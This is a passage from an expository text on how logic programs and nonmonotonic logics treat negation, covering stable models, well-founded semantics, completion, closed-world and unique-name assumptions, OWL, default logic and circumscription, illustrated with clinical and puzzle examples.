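Gelfond and Lifschitz describe stable models as the sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold, given the program as premises. "Not B" in a rule then means that the program gives no grounds for believing B. They applied the definition only to programs with exactly one stable model. Some programs, such as the single rule "p :- not p", have none. If p is left out of the model, the rule derives it, and if p is included, the rule no longer applies and nothing else derives p. Later researchers built answer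 set programming on stable models and allowed programs with any number of them, so they needed a further convention for answering questions. A solver can count a statement as true if it is in at least one stable model, or only if it is in every one.

### Three values instead of two

The well-founded semantics, which Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf introduced in the same year, always gives a program exactly one result, but that result may leave some statements undefined rather than true or false. One way to compute it is to apply Γ repeatedly. If you start by assuming that nothing is true, every "not" succeeds, and the rules derive too much. If you then apply Γ to that overestimate, too many "not" conditions fail, and the rules derive too little. You continue until the two estimates stop changing. Statements in both estimates are true, statements in neither are false, and statements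 only in the larger one are undefined.

Baumgartner, in *The Well-Founded Model*, illustrates the result with a game in which two players take turns moving a piece and a player who cannot move loses:

```
win(X) :- move(X,Y), not win(Y).
move(c,d).   move(a,b).   move(b,a).
```

A position is winning if it has a move to a position that is not winning for the opponent. The computation goes as follows:

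| Positions assumed to be winning | Winning positions that the rules then derive |
|---|---|
| none | a, b, c |
| a, b, c | c |
| c | a, b, c |

After this the estimates repeat. Position c is winning and d is not, because moving from c to d leaves the opponent stuck. Positions a and b are undefined, which fits the game, because from either one the players can only move the piece back and forth forever.

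The program has two stable models. In one, a and c are winning positions, and in the other, b and c are. But neither player can force a win from a or b. Gelfond and Lifschitz point out, for a similar program, that the rule assumes a game whose moves cannot form a loop. The rule does not state this assumption.

If the well-founded semantics leaves no statement undefined, its result is the program's only stable model, so the two semantics can differ only when some statement is undefined.

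### One program, four answers

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, which tests how language models handle negation, use a small program that gets a different result under each of four readings:

```
a :- b.
b :- not c.
c :- not d.
d :- not b.
```

In an everyday version, the letters stand for people who might go to a party. Alice goes if Bob does. Bob goes unless Carol does, Carol goes unless Dan does, and Dan goes unless Bob does. Is Alice going?

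To derive that Alice is going, Prolog must first derive that Bob is going, which it can do only if it tries to derive that Carol is going and fails. To find out whether that attempt fails, it must check whether it can derive that Dan is going, which requires checking the same for Bob. This returns Prolog to the step for Bob, so it repeats the loop and never reaches an answer.

To compute the well-founded semantics, we first assume that nobody is going. Every "not" then succeeds, and the rules derive that all four people are going. If we then assume that all four are going, every "not" fails, and the rules can't derive that anyone is going. These two results keep alternating, so all four statements are undefined.

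The program has no stable model, because assuming either that Bob goes or that he stays away leads to a contradiction. Each of Bob, Carol and Dan appears in the then-part of only one rule, so each goes exactly when the other person named in that rule stays away. If Bob goes, Carol does not, so Dan goes, which means Bob does not. If Bob stays away, Dan goes, so Carol does not, which means Bob goes.

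Because there are no stable models, the answer to "Is Alice going in some stable model?" is no. The answer to "Is Alice going in every stable model?" is yes, but only vacuously, since there is no stable model in which she stays at home.

The English sentences are consistent, though. In classical logic, with "unless" written as "if not", they require at least two of Bob, Carol and Dan to go. For example, Carol and Dan could go while Bob and Alice stay at home. This is not a stable model because the only listed reason for Carol to go is Dan's absence, and Dan is there. People can go to a party for unlisted reasons, but a stable model includes only what can be derived from the listed ones.

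| Reading | Is Alice going? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prolog's search | no answer | the search never ends |
| Well-founded semantics | undefined | nothing settles the loop among Bob, Carol and Dan |
| True in some stable model | no | there are no stable models |
| True in every stable model | yes | there are no stable models |
| Classical formulas | uncertain | Bob may or may not go |

The empty "yes" extends beyond Alice. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) gives the usual definition of entailment for answer set programming, in which a program entails a statement if every answer set contains it (answer sets are stable models of programs that may also have explicit negation). A program without stable models therefore entails everything. If someone added the party rules to the clinic's program, the combined program would entail both that Anna may receive penicillin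 and that she is allergic to it. A solver checking whether Anna needs penicillin in some stable model would return "no", even though her need is a recorded fact. Under the well-founded semantics, the problem would affect only conclusions about the party, since no rule connects the guests to Anna.

The solver Clingo reports a program without stable models as unsatisfiable, so a system that turns its output into "yes" or "no" has to check for that report first. The report does not show what went wrong, because programmers also create loops with an odd number of negations on purpose. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains that a constraint, such as the ban on a dead person breathing, is shorthand for a rule with such a loop. If the data describe someone as both dead and breathing, the loop becomes active and removes every stable model. The same report can come from a contradictory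 record or from the way a translator handled "unless".

### Loops with two rules

A loop with an even number of negations behaves differently. The simplest one has two rules:

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

Let p mean that the day nurse is covering the ward, and q that the night nurse is. If you guess that only p is true, the rule for q drops out, the rule for p loses its condition, and the reduct derives only p. The guess is therefore a stable model, and the same steps show that q alone is one too. If you guess that neither is true, the reduct derives both, and if you guess that both are true, it derives neither, so there are no other stable models.

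Prolog again searches without end, and the well-founded semantics makes both statements undefined. If a statement only has to be in some stable model, the answer is yes for both the day nurse and the night nurse. Someone who asked both questions could conclude that two nurses are on the ward, although no stable model contains both. If a statement has to be in every stable model, the answer is no for each nurse, and the same person could conclude that no nurse is on the ward, although every stable model has one there. Each answer summarizes all the models, so the answers can't be combined as if they described one situation.

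If we add two rules, that the ward is covered if the day nurse is covering it and that it is covered if the night nurse is, then "covered" is in both stable models, and the test that checks every model gives yes. The well-founded semantics still gives undefined, because both rules depend on undefined statements and it does not include reasoning by cases. A person who knew that one nurse or the other must be there would conclude that the ward is covered, so the three-valued answer is too cautious for the question of whether the ward is safe tonight.

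*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* describes such even loops as a way to generate several possible worlds. This is a normal technique in answer set programming, but a translator can also write an even loop by accident.

### "Unless", "except" and "either one or the other"

In one test, Bao and colleagues ask a language model only to translate, and their instructions show where the loops come from. The model is told to write "P unless Q" as a rule that derives p from "not q". It is told to write "X if and only if not Y" as just one rule, which derives x from "not y".

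A single "unless" is harmless. In "birds fly unless they are penguins", flying depends on not being a penguin, but being a penguin does not depend on flying. A loop arises when the exception also depends on the rule. For example, one page of a hospital manual might say that the surgical ward admits a patient unless the medical ward does, while another page says the reverse. Each sentence is sensible on its own. "Except" can also create a loop, as in "room 1 takes everyone except those in room 2, and room 2 takes everyone except those in room 1". Two default rules can form a loop too, if each applies unless the other does.

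"Either one or the other" is harder to translate, because the English phrase has no direction and a rule must have one. Take "either the day nurse or the night nurse is on duty, but not both". A translator who writes only

```
day :- not night.
```

gets a program in which the day nurse is definitely on duty, since no rule could derive that the night nurse is. A translator who writes "night :- not day" gets the night nurse. Writing both rules produces the loop, which at least leaves the question open. The instruction to write "if and only if … does not" as one rule has the same effect. In classical logic, "the day nurse is on duty if and only if the night nurse is not" is equivalent to the same sentence with the nurses exchanged. In a logic program, the order in which the sentence happens to name them decides who is on duty.

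Facts as well as rules can create a loop. Denecker and colleagues describe a file whose owner can give other people access. Anyone with access can pass it on or block someone else, and a block takes effect only if the person who issued it has access. Suppose people are ranked in a hierarchy with the owner at the top, and they give access only to those at their own level or lower and block only those lower down. Then the rules determine who has access in every case. But if the owner gives access to someone who then blocks himself, that person has access exactly when he does not. Adding this one entry produces a paradox even though the rules are the same.

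### Why programs without such loops give one answer

A program has no loop through negation if its predicates can be arranged in layers so that every "not" in a rule applies to a predicate in a lower layer than the rule's conclusion. Logicians call such programs stratified. In the clinic's program, needs and allergic form the bottom layer, and may_receive is in the layer above.

The bottom layer contains no negation, so its facts and rules produce exactly one set of conclusions. This settles every "not" in the next layer, where "not allergic(anna)" is checked by looking for allergic(anna) among those conclusions. That layer then produces one set of conclusions too, and so on upwards, without any guessing. Gelfond and Lifschitz show that a stratified program has exactly one stable model. The well-founded semantics gives the same result, with nothing undefined. Prolog also gives the same answers,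 as long as its search ends and each variable behind a "not" already stands for a particular individual when Prolog reaches it. The clinic's rule with the conditions swapped did not meet the second requirement. As the flu example shows, the search may still run forever if the rules form a loop without negation.

Some early systems required programs to be stratified. Gelfond and Lifschitz mention NAIL!, a database query system of the 1980s that rejected every program that was not, which they considered stricter than necessary. The rule for winning positions is not stratified, because "win" depends on "not win". Yet if the game's only move is from a to b, the program has one stable model, in which a is winning. If there is also a move from b back to a, the program has two. Checking only the rules can therefore reject programs that work, but checking the stable models has to be repeated when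 the facts change.

The translation can also be wrong even when all the readings agree. The clinic's program is stratified, and Anna may receive penicillin under every reading, but only because they all treat her missing allergy entry the same way.

### Putting "not" back into English

A natural way to check a formalization is to translate it back into words and compare the result with the original. The check can fail if the translator turns every kind of negation into a plain "not". Here are the three versions of Anna's case again:

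| Formal version | Plain wording | Wording that keeps the difference |
|---|---|---|
| default negation | A patient may receive penicillin if she needs it and is not allergic. | … if she needs it and nothing on record shows that she is allergic. |
| explicit negation | A patient may receive penicillin if she needs it and is not allergic. | … if she needs it and the record shows that she is not allergic. |
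| classical logic | A patient may receive penicillin if she needs it and is not allergic. | … if she needs it and is in fact not allergic, whatever the record shows. |

All three plain wordings match the clinic's original rule, so every version would pass the check. A doctor who read the longer wordings would probably object at once to the one for default negation. *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (2019) gives such longer wordings for the railway crossing: "you can cross if you have no information on a train coming" and "you can cross if you have evidence that no train is coming".

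Current research does not always preserve the difference between "false" and "cannot be derived" in its wording. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* uses a fixed phrase for explicit negation, translating "-fly(penguin)" as "fly(penguin) is explicitly false". But Bao and colleagues render default negation with sentences such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". That is reasonable in a test where the instructions can specify how to read "not". A nurse who reads "Anna may receive penicillin because she is not allergic" has no such instructions. She would know what to check if the sentence ended with "because her record contains no allergy".

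Removing a double negative can also change a program's meaning. In English and in classical logic, two negations cancel out, so an editor might shorten "p if it is not the case that not p" to "p if p". As a program, "p :- p" has one stable model, in which p is false. But *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* shows that "p :- not not p" has both that model and one in which p is true, so the edit would remove a possibility.

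"There is no evidence that" is not always the better wording, however. Denecker and colleagues show this with the one-rule program "P :- not Q", whose only stable model makes P true and Q false. In their first interpretation, an earthquake has separated a man from his family, Q means that the family is safe, and P means that he is unhappy. The rule has to mean that he is unhappy if he does not know that they are safe. With a plain "not", the program would imply that his family is not safe, which nobody has established. In their other interpretation, Q means that Lincoln is alive and P means that he is dead. The plain "not" is correct here, because whether Lincoln is dead does not depend on what anyone knows.

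The solver's computation is the same in both cases. Denecker and colleagues conclude that two programmers could run the same program, get the same output and have completely different ideas of what it means. They argue that a plain "not" is justified when the program has complete knowledge of the matter, because failure to derive a statement then shows that it is false. Translating the clinic's rule back into English therefore requires knowing how the clinic keeps its allergy records, which is not in the program.

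## When the listed rules, objects and names are taken as complete

A solver can fail to derive a statement because a fact is missing, a rule is missing, a medicine was never listed, or one patient's name is spelled two ways. Three assumptions rule out the last three causes. Under completion, the listed rules for a conclusion are the only ones. Under domain closure, the named objects are the only ones that exist. Under the unique name assumption, different names refer to different things.

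Databases and logic programs usually make all these assumptions together. Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas observe in *Logic and Databases* that database systems rely on such assumptions whenever they evaluate a query.

### From "if" to "if and only if"

Suppose a clinic offers a free flu vaccine to anyone over 65 and to anyone who lives with a frail person:

```
eligible(X) :- over_65(X).
eligible(X) :- lives_with(X,Y), frail(Y).
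```

Clark's transformation turns these rules into a single definition. It first gives both rules the same variable in the then-part. A variable that occurs only in the if-part, such as Y, becomes "there is some y":

```
Eligible(x) ← Over65(x)
Eligible(x) ← ∃y (LivesWith(x,y) ∧ Frail(y))
```

Two rules with the same conclusion amount to one rule with "or" between the conditions. The last step replaces "if" with "if and only if":

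$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Eligible}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{Over65}(x) \lor \exists y\,(\text{LivesWith}(x,y) \land \text{Frail}(y))\big)$$

A fact about a named person also counts as a rule. If the program lists Maria as eligible, the definition of eligibility includes "or x = maria". A predicate with no facts or rules becomes false of everything.

Completion turns "eligible if A" and "eligible if B" into "eligible if and only if A or B". In classical logic, the original rules already let you infer from "not eligible" that A is false. Completion also lets you infer that anyone who meets neither condition is not eligible, and that anyone who is eligible meets at least one of them.

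Tom is 40, lives alone and works in a nursing home. Is he eligible? The answer is "uncertain" if the two rules are ordinary classical formulas, and "no" with the completion. If another page of the policy offers the vaccine to care workers, that "no" is wrong even though every fact about Tom is correct. The rules for putting Service F into production had the same gap.

The other added inference can produce facts that nobody recorded. Suppose a translator completes only the eligibility rules and then receives a letter confirming that Dana, who is 30, is eligible. If the translator adds this fact to the completed definition, it follows that Dana lives with someone frail. If the translator instead adds it to the program before completing the rules, the definition gains "or x = dana", and nothing follows about Dana's household.

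Completion is right when the text states that its list is exhaustive. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Kowalski cites a subsection of the British Nationality Act 1981 which states that nobody can be a Commonwealth citizen or a British subject except under the Act. Under the completed rules, someone who meets none of the Act's conditions is not a British subject, as intended. Elsewhere the Act often makes the same point by adding "otherwise not" after a list of conditions.

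Kowalski worries that negation as failure adds the "only if" half of every definition, whether or not the writer intended it. The proposed remedy is for the writer to declare which predicates have all their rules in the program, and for the solver to use negation as failure only for those. With a local closed world, the writer similarly declares which kinds of facts are listed completely.

Completion is weaker than the closed-world assumption when rules form a circle. In the flu example, where Anna and Ben each have the flu if the other does, the completion leaves open whether both have it or neither does. Grant and Minker (1989) use a program of this form in *Deductive database theories* to show that the two assumptions differ. Circles can also run through "not". According to *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, the completion of "a :- not a" is a contradiction, while two rules like those for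 the day nurse and the night nurse become "one is on duty if and only if the other is not", which leaves open which nurse is on duty.

Writing out the completion can also expose a bad translation. Someone might translate "a course is empty if no student is enrolled in it" as

```
empty_course(C) :- course(C), not enrolled(S,C).
```

In the completion, a course is empty if and only if *some* student is not enrolled in it. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* points out that a course Mary is taking therefore counts as empty if Sally is not taking it. Defining a separate predicate for "has an enrolment" and negating that solves the problem.

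### A two-row table in first-order logic

In 1984 Reiter showed how to write a relational database, one that stores its facts in tables, as a set of first-order formulas that entail the database's own answers. Suppose a clinic has three patients, Anna, Ben and Clara, and its table of penicillin allergies has a row for Ben and a row for Clara. In the form that Gallaire and colleagues give, Reiter's axioms for this table are:

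| Kind of axiom | For this table |
|---|---|
| Facts | Allergic(ben), Allergic(clara) |
| Completion | ∀x (Allergic(x) → x = ben ∨ x = clara) |
| Unique names | anna ≠ ben, anna ≠ clara, ben ≠ clara |
| Domain closure | ∀x (x = anna ∨ x = ben ∨ x = clara) |
| Equality | x = x; if x = y, then y = x; if x = y and y = z, then x = z; if x is allergic and x = y, then y is allergic |

The completion axiom and the unique name axioms together imply that Anna is not allergic. If she were, the completion axiom would require her to be Ben or Clara, and the unique name axioms rule out both. The completion axiom alone would not be enough, because "Anna" could be another name for Clara.

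Together, the axioms allow only one situation. Domain closure and unique names fix the number of patients at exactly three. The facts make two of them allergic, and the completion axiom makes the third not allergic. Every question in this vocabulary therefore has a definite answer. If you remove one kind of axiom, some answers become uncertain again:

| Axioms removed | Question | Answer before | Answer after |
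|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Is Anna allergic? | no | uncertain |
| Unique names | How many patients are allergic? | two | one or two |
| Domain closure | Is everyone except Anna allergic? | yes | uncertain |

With 1,000 patients, the unique name axioms alone would number 499,500. Gallaire and colleagues accept that reasoning from all these axioms would be inefficient. A real database gets the same answers by checking each query directly against its tables, so a user never sees the axioms.

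The completion axiom for an allergy table can be badly wrong. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared the hospital and primary care records of 223 patients in Madrid who had a drug allergy on record somewhere. The hospital system's allergy section had an entry for 182 of them, and the primary care system's had one for 124. In 12 of the 88 cases with entries in both, the two systems listed entirely different allergies. One patient's allergy was missing from the electronic record, so no alert appeared, and the patient went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

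A completion axiom for the primary care table would imply that 99 of these 223 patients have no drug allergy. Completing each table separately and then combining the axioms would produce a contradiction, because 94 patients had entries only in the hospital system. Combining the tables before completing them avoids the contradiction, but it also treats any allergy missing from both tables as nonexistent, including those of five patients whose doctors had mentioned them only in free text.

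### When only the named things exist

Domain closure matters most for questions about "all", "none" or "only". Suppose a doctor asks whether all of Anna's medicines are safe with penicillin. Her record lists paracetamol and lisinopril, and the program contains facts stating that each is safe. The program checks these two and answers "yes". In classical logic the answer is "uncertain", because she might take a third medicine that isn't listed.

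Reiter's closed-world definition only partly closes this gap, because it adds negations only for named things. If methotrexate appears anywhere in the program, the definition adds that Anna does not take it. But if a specialist at another hospital prescribed it and the program has no name for it, the definition adds nothing about it. Domain closure assumes that there are no unnamed drugs, so the answer becomes "yes". That answer is dangerous for a patient who takes methotrexate, because penicillins can slow the drug's removal from the body.

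*Perceptions of chief clinical information officers*, an interview study in the English health service, suggests that such gaps are familiar to hospitals. Participants often mentioned how hard it was to establish an accurate list of a patient's current medicines, especially when the patient moved between services. They knew that another provider probably had the information. Clinicians often checked with the patient or compared several sources, but domain closure gives a program no basis for requesting such checks.

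Wording the question more carefully can avoid the assumption. Gallaire and colleagues ask "Who is not a full professor?" of a database that names four people, two of them full professors. The database returns the other two. If someone then added a cook to an unrelated table, the answer would include the cook too. "Which members of the teaching staff are not full professors?" limits the answer to teaching staff, so it does not need domain closure. It still depends on a complete staff list, which a person can check, unlike a list of everything that exists.

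In a seating puzzle about seven named guests, domain closure is right because the text fixes who is there. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a paper on translating reasoning problems for solvers, explains that a translation into first-order logic starts with this choice, as the translator specifies the set of objects under consideration before choosing any predicates. The assumption is also right for "Is every bed on the ward occupied?" if the ward has twelve numbered beds and the program lists all twelve.

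No axiom can list every number. In *Second-Order Specifications and Quantifier Elimination for Consistent Query Answering in Databases*, Bertossi (2021) applies domain closure in such cases only to the values that occur in the tables. If the tables contain doses of 500 and 1,000 milligrams, the resulting theory implies that no dose lies between them.

### When different names mean different things

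Suppose a nurse files a penicillin allergy under "A. Novak", and a doctor later asks whether Anna Novak is allergic. If the translator writes the names as a_novak and anna_novak, a program that makes the unique name assumption treats them as two people and returns "no". Without that assumption, the answer is "uncertain", because both names could be Anna's. The allergy is in the data this time, so a search for missing entries would not find the problem.

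The assumption also makes counts too high. If three reports of a bad reaction name the same patient as "Anna Novak", "A. Novak" and "Ana Novak", the program counts three patients. Databases of drug side effects have this problem on a large scale. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* lists several causes, including misspelled names of patients or drugs and follow-up reports with new identification numbers. A patient, a doctor and a drug company may also each report the same case.

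*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that duplicates occur in about 5 to 10 percent of hospital records. It also cites evidence that matching errors are more common for patients from ethnic minorities, particularly those whose names do not follow Western conventions. An allergy is therefore more likely to be recorded under a second name for these patients than for others.

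Software that looks for such duplicates misses some. Barboi and colleagues tested a common matching method on 62,000 pairs of records that two people had also reviewed by hand. The method found between 70 and 97 percent of the true matches, depending on the database and the patients' age group. The reviewers disagreed about 3.9 percent of the pairs, so even someone who can see both records may not be able to tell whether they belong to one person.

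The reverse mistake is to use one name for two people. If the clinic has two patients named Anna Novak and the translator writes both as anna_novak, each is recorded as having the other's allergies. Dropping the unique name assumption does not help, because classical logic still requires each name to stand for exactly one thing.

The unique name assumption is right when an office gives each person exactly one identifier. A program can reliably answer "How many candidates sat the exam?" by counting candidate numbers, but counting the names on the answer sheets would be less reliable.

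Reiter also allowed a theory to make the assumption for some names and not for others. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* (Lifschitz, Pichotta and Yang, 2012) illustrates this with a table of suppliers. Acme supplies the first part, Foo supplies the second, and the third part's supplier was not recorded. A placeholder stands for the unrecorded supplier, which may be Acme, Foo or another company, so there are two or three suppliers. The theory can still include an axiom that this supplier is not one of the parts.

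Answer set solvers do not handle such placeholders directly, because they treat different names as different objects. Lifschitz and colleagues address this by adding a predicate for "is the same as", with rules that make it behave like equality. If a translator did this for the two Novak names and left open whether they refer to the same person, the program would have one stable model in which Anna is allergic and another in which she is not. A solver that accepted only conclusions true in every stable model would then not derive that she may receive penicillin.

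### The contrast with OWL

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a standard for describing things and categories so that programs can reason about them. It makes neither the closed-world assumption nor the unique name assumption. This suits the web, where many sites publish partial descriptions and use their own names for the same things. An author can use the property *sameAs* to state that two names refer to the same thing, or *differentFrom* to state that they refer to different things. If neither is stated or follows from other statements, the names could refer to one thing or two.

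In OWL, therefore, neither an empty allergy record nor an entry for "A. Novak" is enough to determine whether Anna is allergic. Once someone adds that A. Novak and Anna Novak are the same person, it follows that Anna is allergic. To get a "yes" to the question about her medicines, someone would have to state that paracetamol and lisinopril are the only ones she takes.

OWL and a database can also handle the same mistake differently. Suppose each patient has exactly one family doctor, but Anna's record names both Dr Lee and Dr M. Lee. A database that enforces the one-doctor rule reports an error. An OWL reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from OWL descriptions, concludes that Dr Lee and Dr M. Lee are the same person, because Anna can have only one family doctor. If they are two people and one entry is out of date, the reasoner gives no warning and applies everything recorded about one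 doctor to the other. If someone had declared them different, the reasoner would have found a contradiction.

OWL does not treat different names as different things by default, which can prevent overcounting but can also cause undercounting. Suppose a pharmacist must review any patient who takes at least two antibiotics, and a record lists amoxicillin and Amoxil, a brand name for amoxicillin. A database that compares names counts two antibiotics and requests a needless review. In OWL, it does not follow that the patient takes two. But if the record lists amoxicillin and doxycycline, which are different drugs, that conclusion still does not follow until someone declares them different. Without that declaration, the patient misses a review that the database would have requested.

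## Strict rules, rules with exceptions, and facts that persist

A translator who wants to add nothing to a text can't always rely on classical logic. It returned "uncertain" about Anna's penicillin and Tom's vaccine, but with general statements it often goes further than the text. It turns "birds fly" into a rule without exceptions, and it treats "if", "all" and contradictions differently from everyday speech.

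### Where classical logic goes beyond the text

The usual translation of "birds fly" is

$$\forall x\,(\text{Bird}(x) \rightarrow \text{Flies}(x))$$

If a translator renders "birds fly" as "all birds fly", then adding that Pingu does not fly implies that Pingu is not a bird. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, make the same point about "university professors teach", whose formula rules out professors who don't teach. A translator could weaken the rule to "professors who are not abnormal teach". But a prover then cannot derive that Professor Jones teaches without proof that she is not abnormal, and nobody can list every way a professor might be abnormal.

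The standard translation of "if P, then Q" into classical logic is the material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P is false, so if Anna never takes penicillin, the formula for "if Anna takes penicillin, she will turn into a frog" is true. Denying a conditional causes a worse problem. Suppose a doctor writes, "It is not true that if Anna takes penicillin, she will get a rash." The direct translation entails that Anna takes penicillin, because the conditional can be false only if she does.

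"All" has a similar problem with empty classes. Once the formulas include the fact that ward 5 has no patients, they entail both that all patients on ward 5 have had an allergy check and that none of them has.

A contradiction entails every statement, which logicians call explosion. Suppose one record lists Ben as diabetic and another lists him as not diabetic. The first record implies that Ben is diabetic or Anna is allergic to penicillin, because an "or" statement is true if either part is true. The second record rules out that Ben is diabetic, so Anna must be allergic. The same steps prove that she is not allergic. A system that reports "true" as soon as it finds a proof could therefore confirm to a nurse that Anna is allergic or that she is not, depending on which the nurse asked about.

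One repair is to reason from the largest consistent parts of the data. Suppose the data has three entries: "Ben is diabetic and is 40", "Ben is not diabetic and is 40" and "Anna needs penicillin". The two largest consistent parts each leave out one of the entries about Ben. *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two ways to continue. A system can use only the entries in both parts and conclude nothing about Ben. Or it can accept whatever follows from each part separately and also conclude that Ben is 40. Both methods keep the contradiction from affecting Anna, but someone has to choose between them.

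### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which appeared as a journal article the following year, added rules with exceptions to classical logic. A default rule has three parts:

$$\frac{A : B}{C}$$

It means "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, then conclude C". For professors, the rule is

$$\frac{\text{Professor}(x) : \text{Teaches}(x)}{\text{Teaches}(x)}$$

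This definition looks circular, because what you believe depends on which defaults you have applied. Reiter solves this with a guess-and-check test like the one for stable models. You guess a set of beliefs *E* and discard every default whose B contradicts *E*. The remaining defaults become ordinary inference rules from A to C. If the facts, classical logic and these rules produce exactly *E*, *E* is an extension, meaning an acceptable set of beliefs. A theory can have one extension, several or none.

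Brewka and colleagues apply the test to three versions of the professor example:

| What the theory contains besides the default that professors teach | Extensions | Does Jones teach? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones is a professor | one | yes |
| Jones is a professor and a department chair; strict rule that chairs do not teach | one | no |
| Jones is a professor and a department chair; default that chairs do not teach | two | yes in one, no in the other |

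With the strict rule, any guess that includes "Jones teaches" is contradictory and fails the test. If both rules are defaults, applying either one blocks the other. In English, "department chairs don't teach" could mean either the strict rule or the default, and the translator's choice determines whether the question has a definite answer.

As with Anna's allergy, an exception that nobody recorded has no effect. In a legal example from Antoniou, a researcher on default reasoning, the authorities usually expel a foreigner who has committed a crime, but political refugees are an exception. The default rule yields "expel" whenever that is consistent with the file, including for a refugee whose status is missing from it.

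People may adopt a default because it is usually right or because the opposite mistake would be worse. Antoniou's example of the second kind is the presumption of innocence. A clinic could also assume that a patient is allergic until someone has asked. Both kinds of default have the same form in Reiter's format, so a reader cannot tell from the rule whether its conclusion is likely or only safer to assume.

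Default logic doesn't prevent explosion. Brewka and colleagues note that if the facts themselves are contradictory, the theory has a single extension, which contains every statement. Default logic is also harder to automate than classical logic. A classical prover can eventually find a proof of anything that follows from its premises, but no program can do the same for first-order default logic. To apply a default, a program must establish that something cannot be proved, and no general method exists for that.

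### Circumscription

McCarthy approached exceptions differently, starting from an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of his 1980 paper on circumscription, he imagines someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. If you add that there is no bridge, the person proposes a helicopter. If you then explain the solution, the person objects that the boat might leak.

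Programs usually represent the puzzle by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the crossing begins at 331 and ends at 000. McCarthy asks what justifies translating the English text this way, since the representation does not follow from the puzzle's sentences, even with general knowledge about boats added. None of the numbers stands for a bridge, so the translator has excluded crossing by one without writing any statement about bridges.

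Circumscription makes this exclusion explicit. It assumes that a chosen predicate is true of as few things as the stated facts allow. If *A*(*P*) is a theory that uses the predicate *P*, its circumscription is

$$A(P) \land \neg\exists p\,[A(p) \land p < P]$$

Circumscribing a predicate *P* adds to the theory a statement that no other predicate *p* could take the place of *P* and be true of only some, or none, of the things *P* is true of. To handle exceptions, a translator writes "professors who are not abnormal teach" and circumscribes "abnormal". If nothing in the theory requires Professor Jones to be abnormal, she counts as normal and therefore teaches.

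This works only if the translator makes two further choices correctly. According to Brewka and colleagues, the translator must declare that "teaches" may change while abnormal cases are being minimized. Otherwise, a situation in which Jones is abnormal and does not teach can be compared only with others in which she does not teach. She is abnormal in all of those, so the situation counts as minimal, and it no longer follows that she teaches. The translator also needs a separate "abnormal" predicate for each rule. If "professors teach" and "professors publish" share one, a department chair who does not teach is abnormal under both rules, and it no longer follows that she publishes.

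Circumscription can also change the meaning of "or". An example in *The Formalism of Circumscription*, another part of McCarthy's paper, starts from the statement that A is a block or B is a block. After circumscription, either A is the only block or B is, so they can't both be blocks. Anna's doctor recorded an allergy to penicillin or ibuprofen, which left open the possibility that she is allergic to both. Circumscribing "allergic" would rule that out. If a test then confirmed the penicillin allergy, the program would conclude that ibuprofen is safe for her.

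McCarthy noted that puzzles, by convention, mention everything relevant, so a solver may treat the result of circumscription as a valid inference. Someone who met these six people at a real river should treat "there is no bridge" as a conjecture and might look upstream for one. McCarthy did not think probabilities could replace this kind of reasoning, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely one is.

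### When two defaults conflict

The standard example of conflicting defaults is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not, so the defaults support opposite conclusions about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

In default logic, both defaults apply at first. If you apply the one about Quakers, you conclude that Nixon was a pacifist, and this blocks the one about Republicans. If you start with Republicans, you conclude that he was not a pacifist, and the default about Quakers is blocked. The theory therefore has two extensions, and the answer depends on how the system combines them:

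| How the system treats the rules | Was Nixon a pacifist? | Was he a non-pacifist? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules in classical logic | yes | yes |
| Defaults, accepting what is in every extension (sceptical) | no conclusion | no conclusion |
| Defaults, accepting what is in at least one extension (credulous) | yes | yes |
| Defaults, with priority for the rule about Quakers | yes | no |

The strict and credulous rows contain the same answers for different reasons. The strict rules are contradictory, so they entail every statement. The credulous answers come from two consistent sets of beliefs, and neither set entails anything unrelated to Nixon's pacifism.

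A sceptical system does not choose between conflicting rules, while a credulous one shows which positions are defensible so that a person can choose. Either can mislead someone who does not know which kind it is. Suppose one hospital guideline recommends aspirin for patients with a certain heart condition, another advises against it for patients with ulcers, and a doctor asks about a patient who has both. If a credulous system answers "yes", the doctor cannot tell from the answer that the second guideline advises against aspirin. A sceptical system derives no recommendation, and if the program treats what it cannot derive as false, the doctor sees a "no" with no sign that the first guideline recommends it.

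Some conflicts have a conventional solution. Penguins are a kind of bird, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly" because it is more specific. In law, a later statute can override an earlier one. Brewka and colleagues describe a version of circumscription in which the translator ranks the "abnormal" predicates, so that avoiding exceptions to the penguin rule takes priority over avoiding exceptions to the bird rule. But specificity does not help with Nixon, because neither "Quaker" nor "Republican" is a subcategory of the other.

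Even a sceptical system can reach a conclusion that rests on a conflict. Suppose that Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, nobody is both a dove and a hawk, and both doves and hawks are normally politically active. Nixon, who is a Quaker and a Republican, is then politically active in every extension, so the system accepts that he is, although it accepts neither that he is a dove nor that he is a hawk. *Non-monotonic Logic* reports the philosopher John Horty's advice to accept such conclusions when they are valuable and mistakes do little harm, and to avoid them when mistakes become more harmful. The formulas about Nixon don't specify how valuable the conclusion is or how harmful a mistake would be.

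### The frame problem

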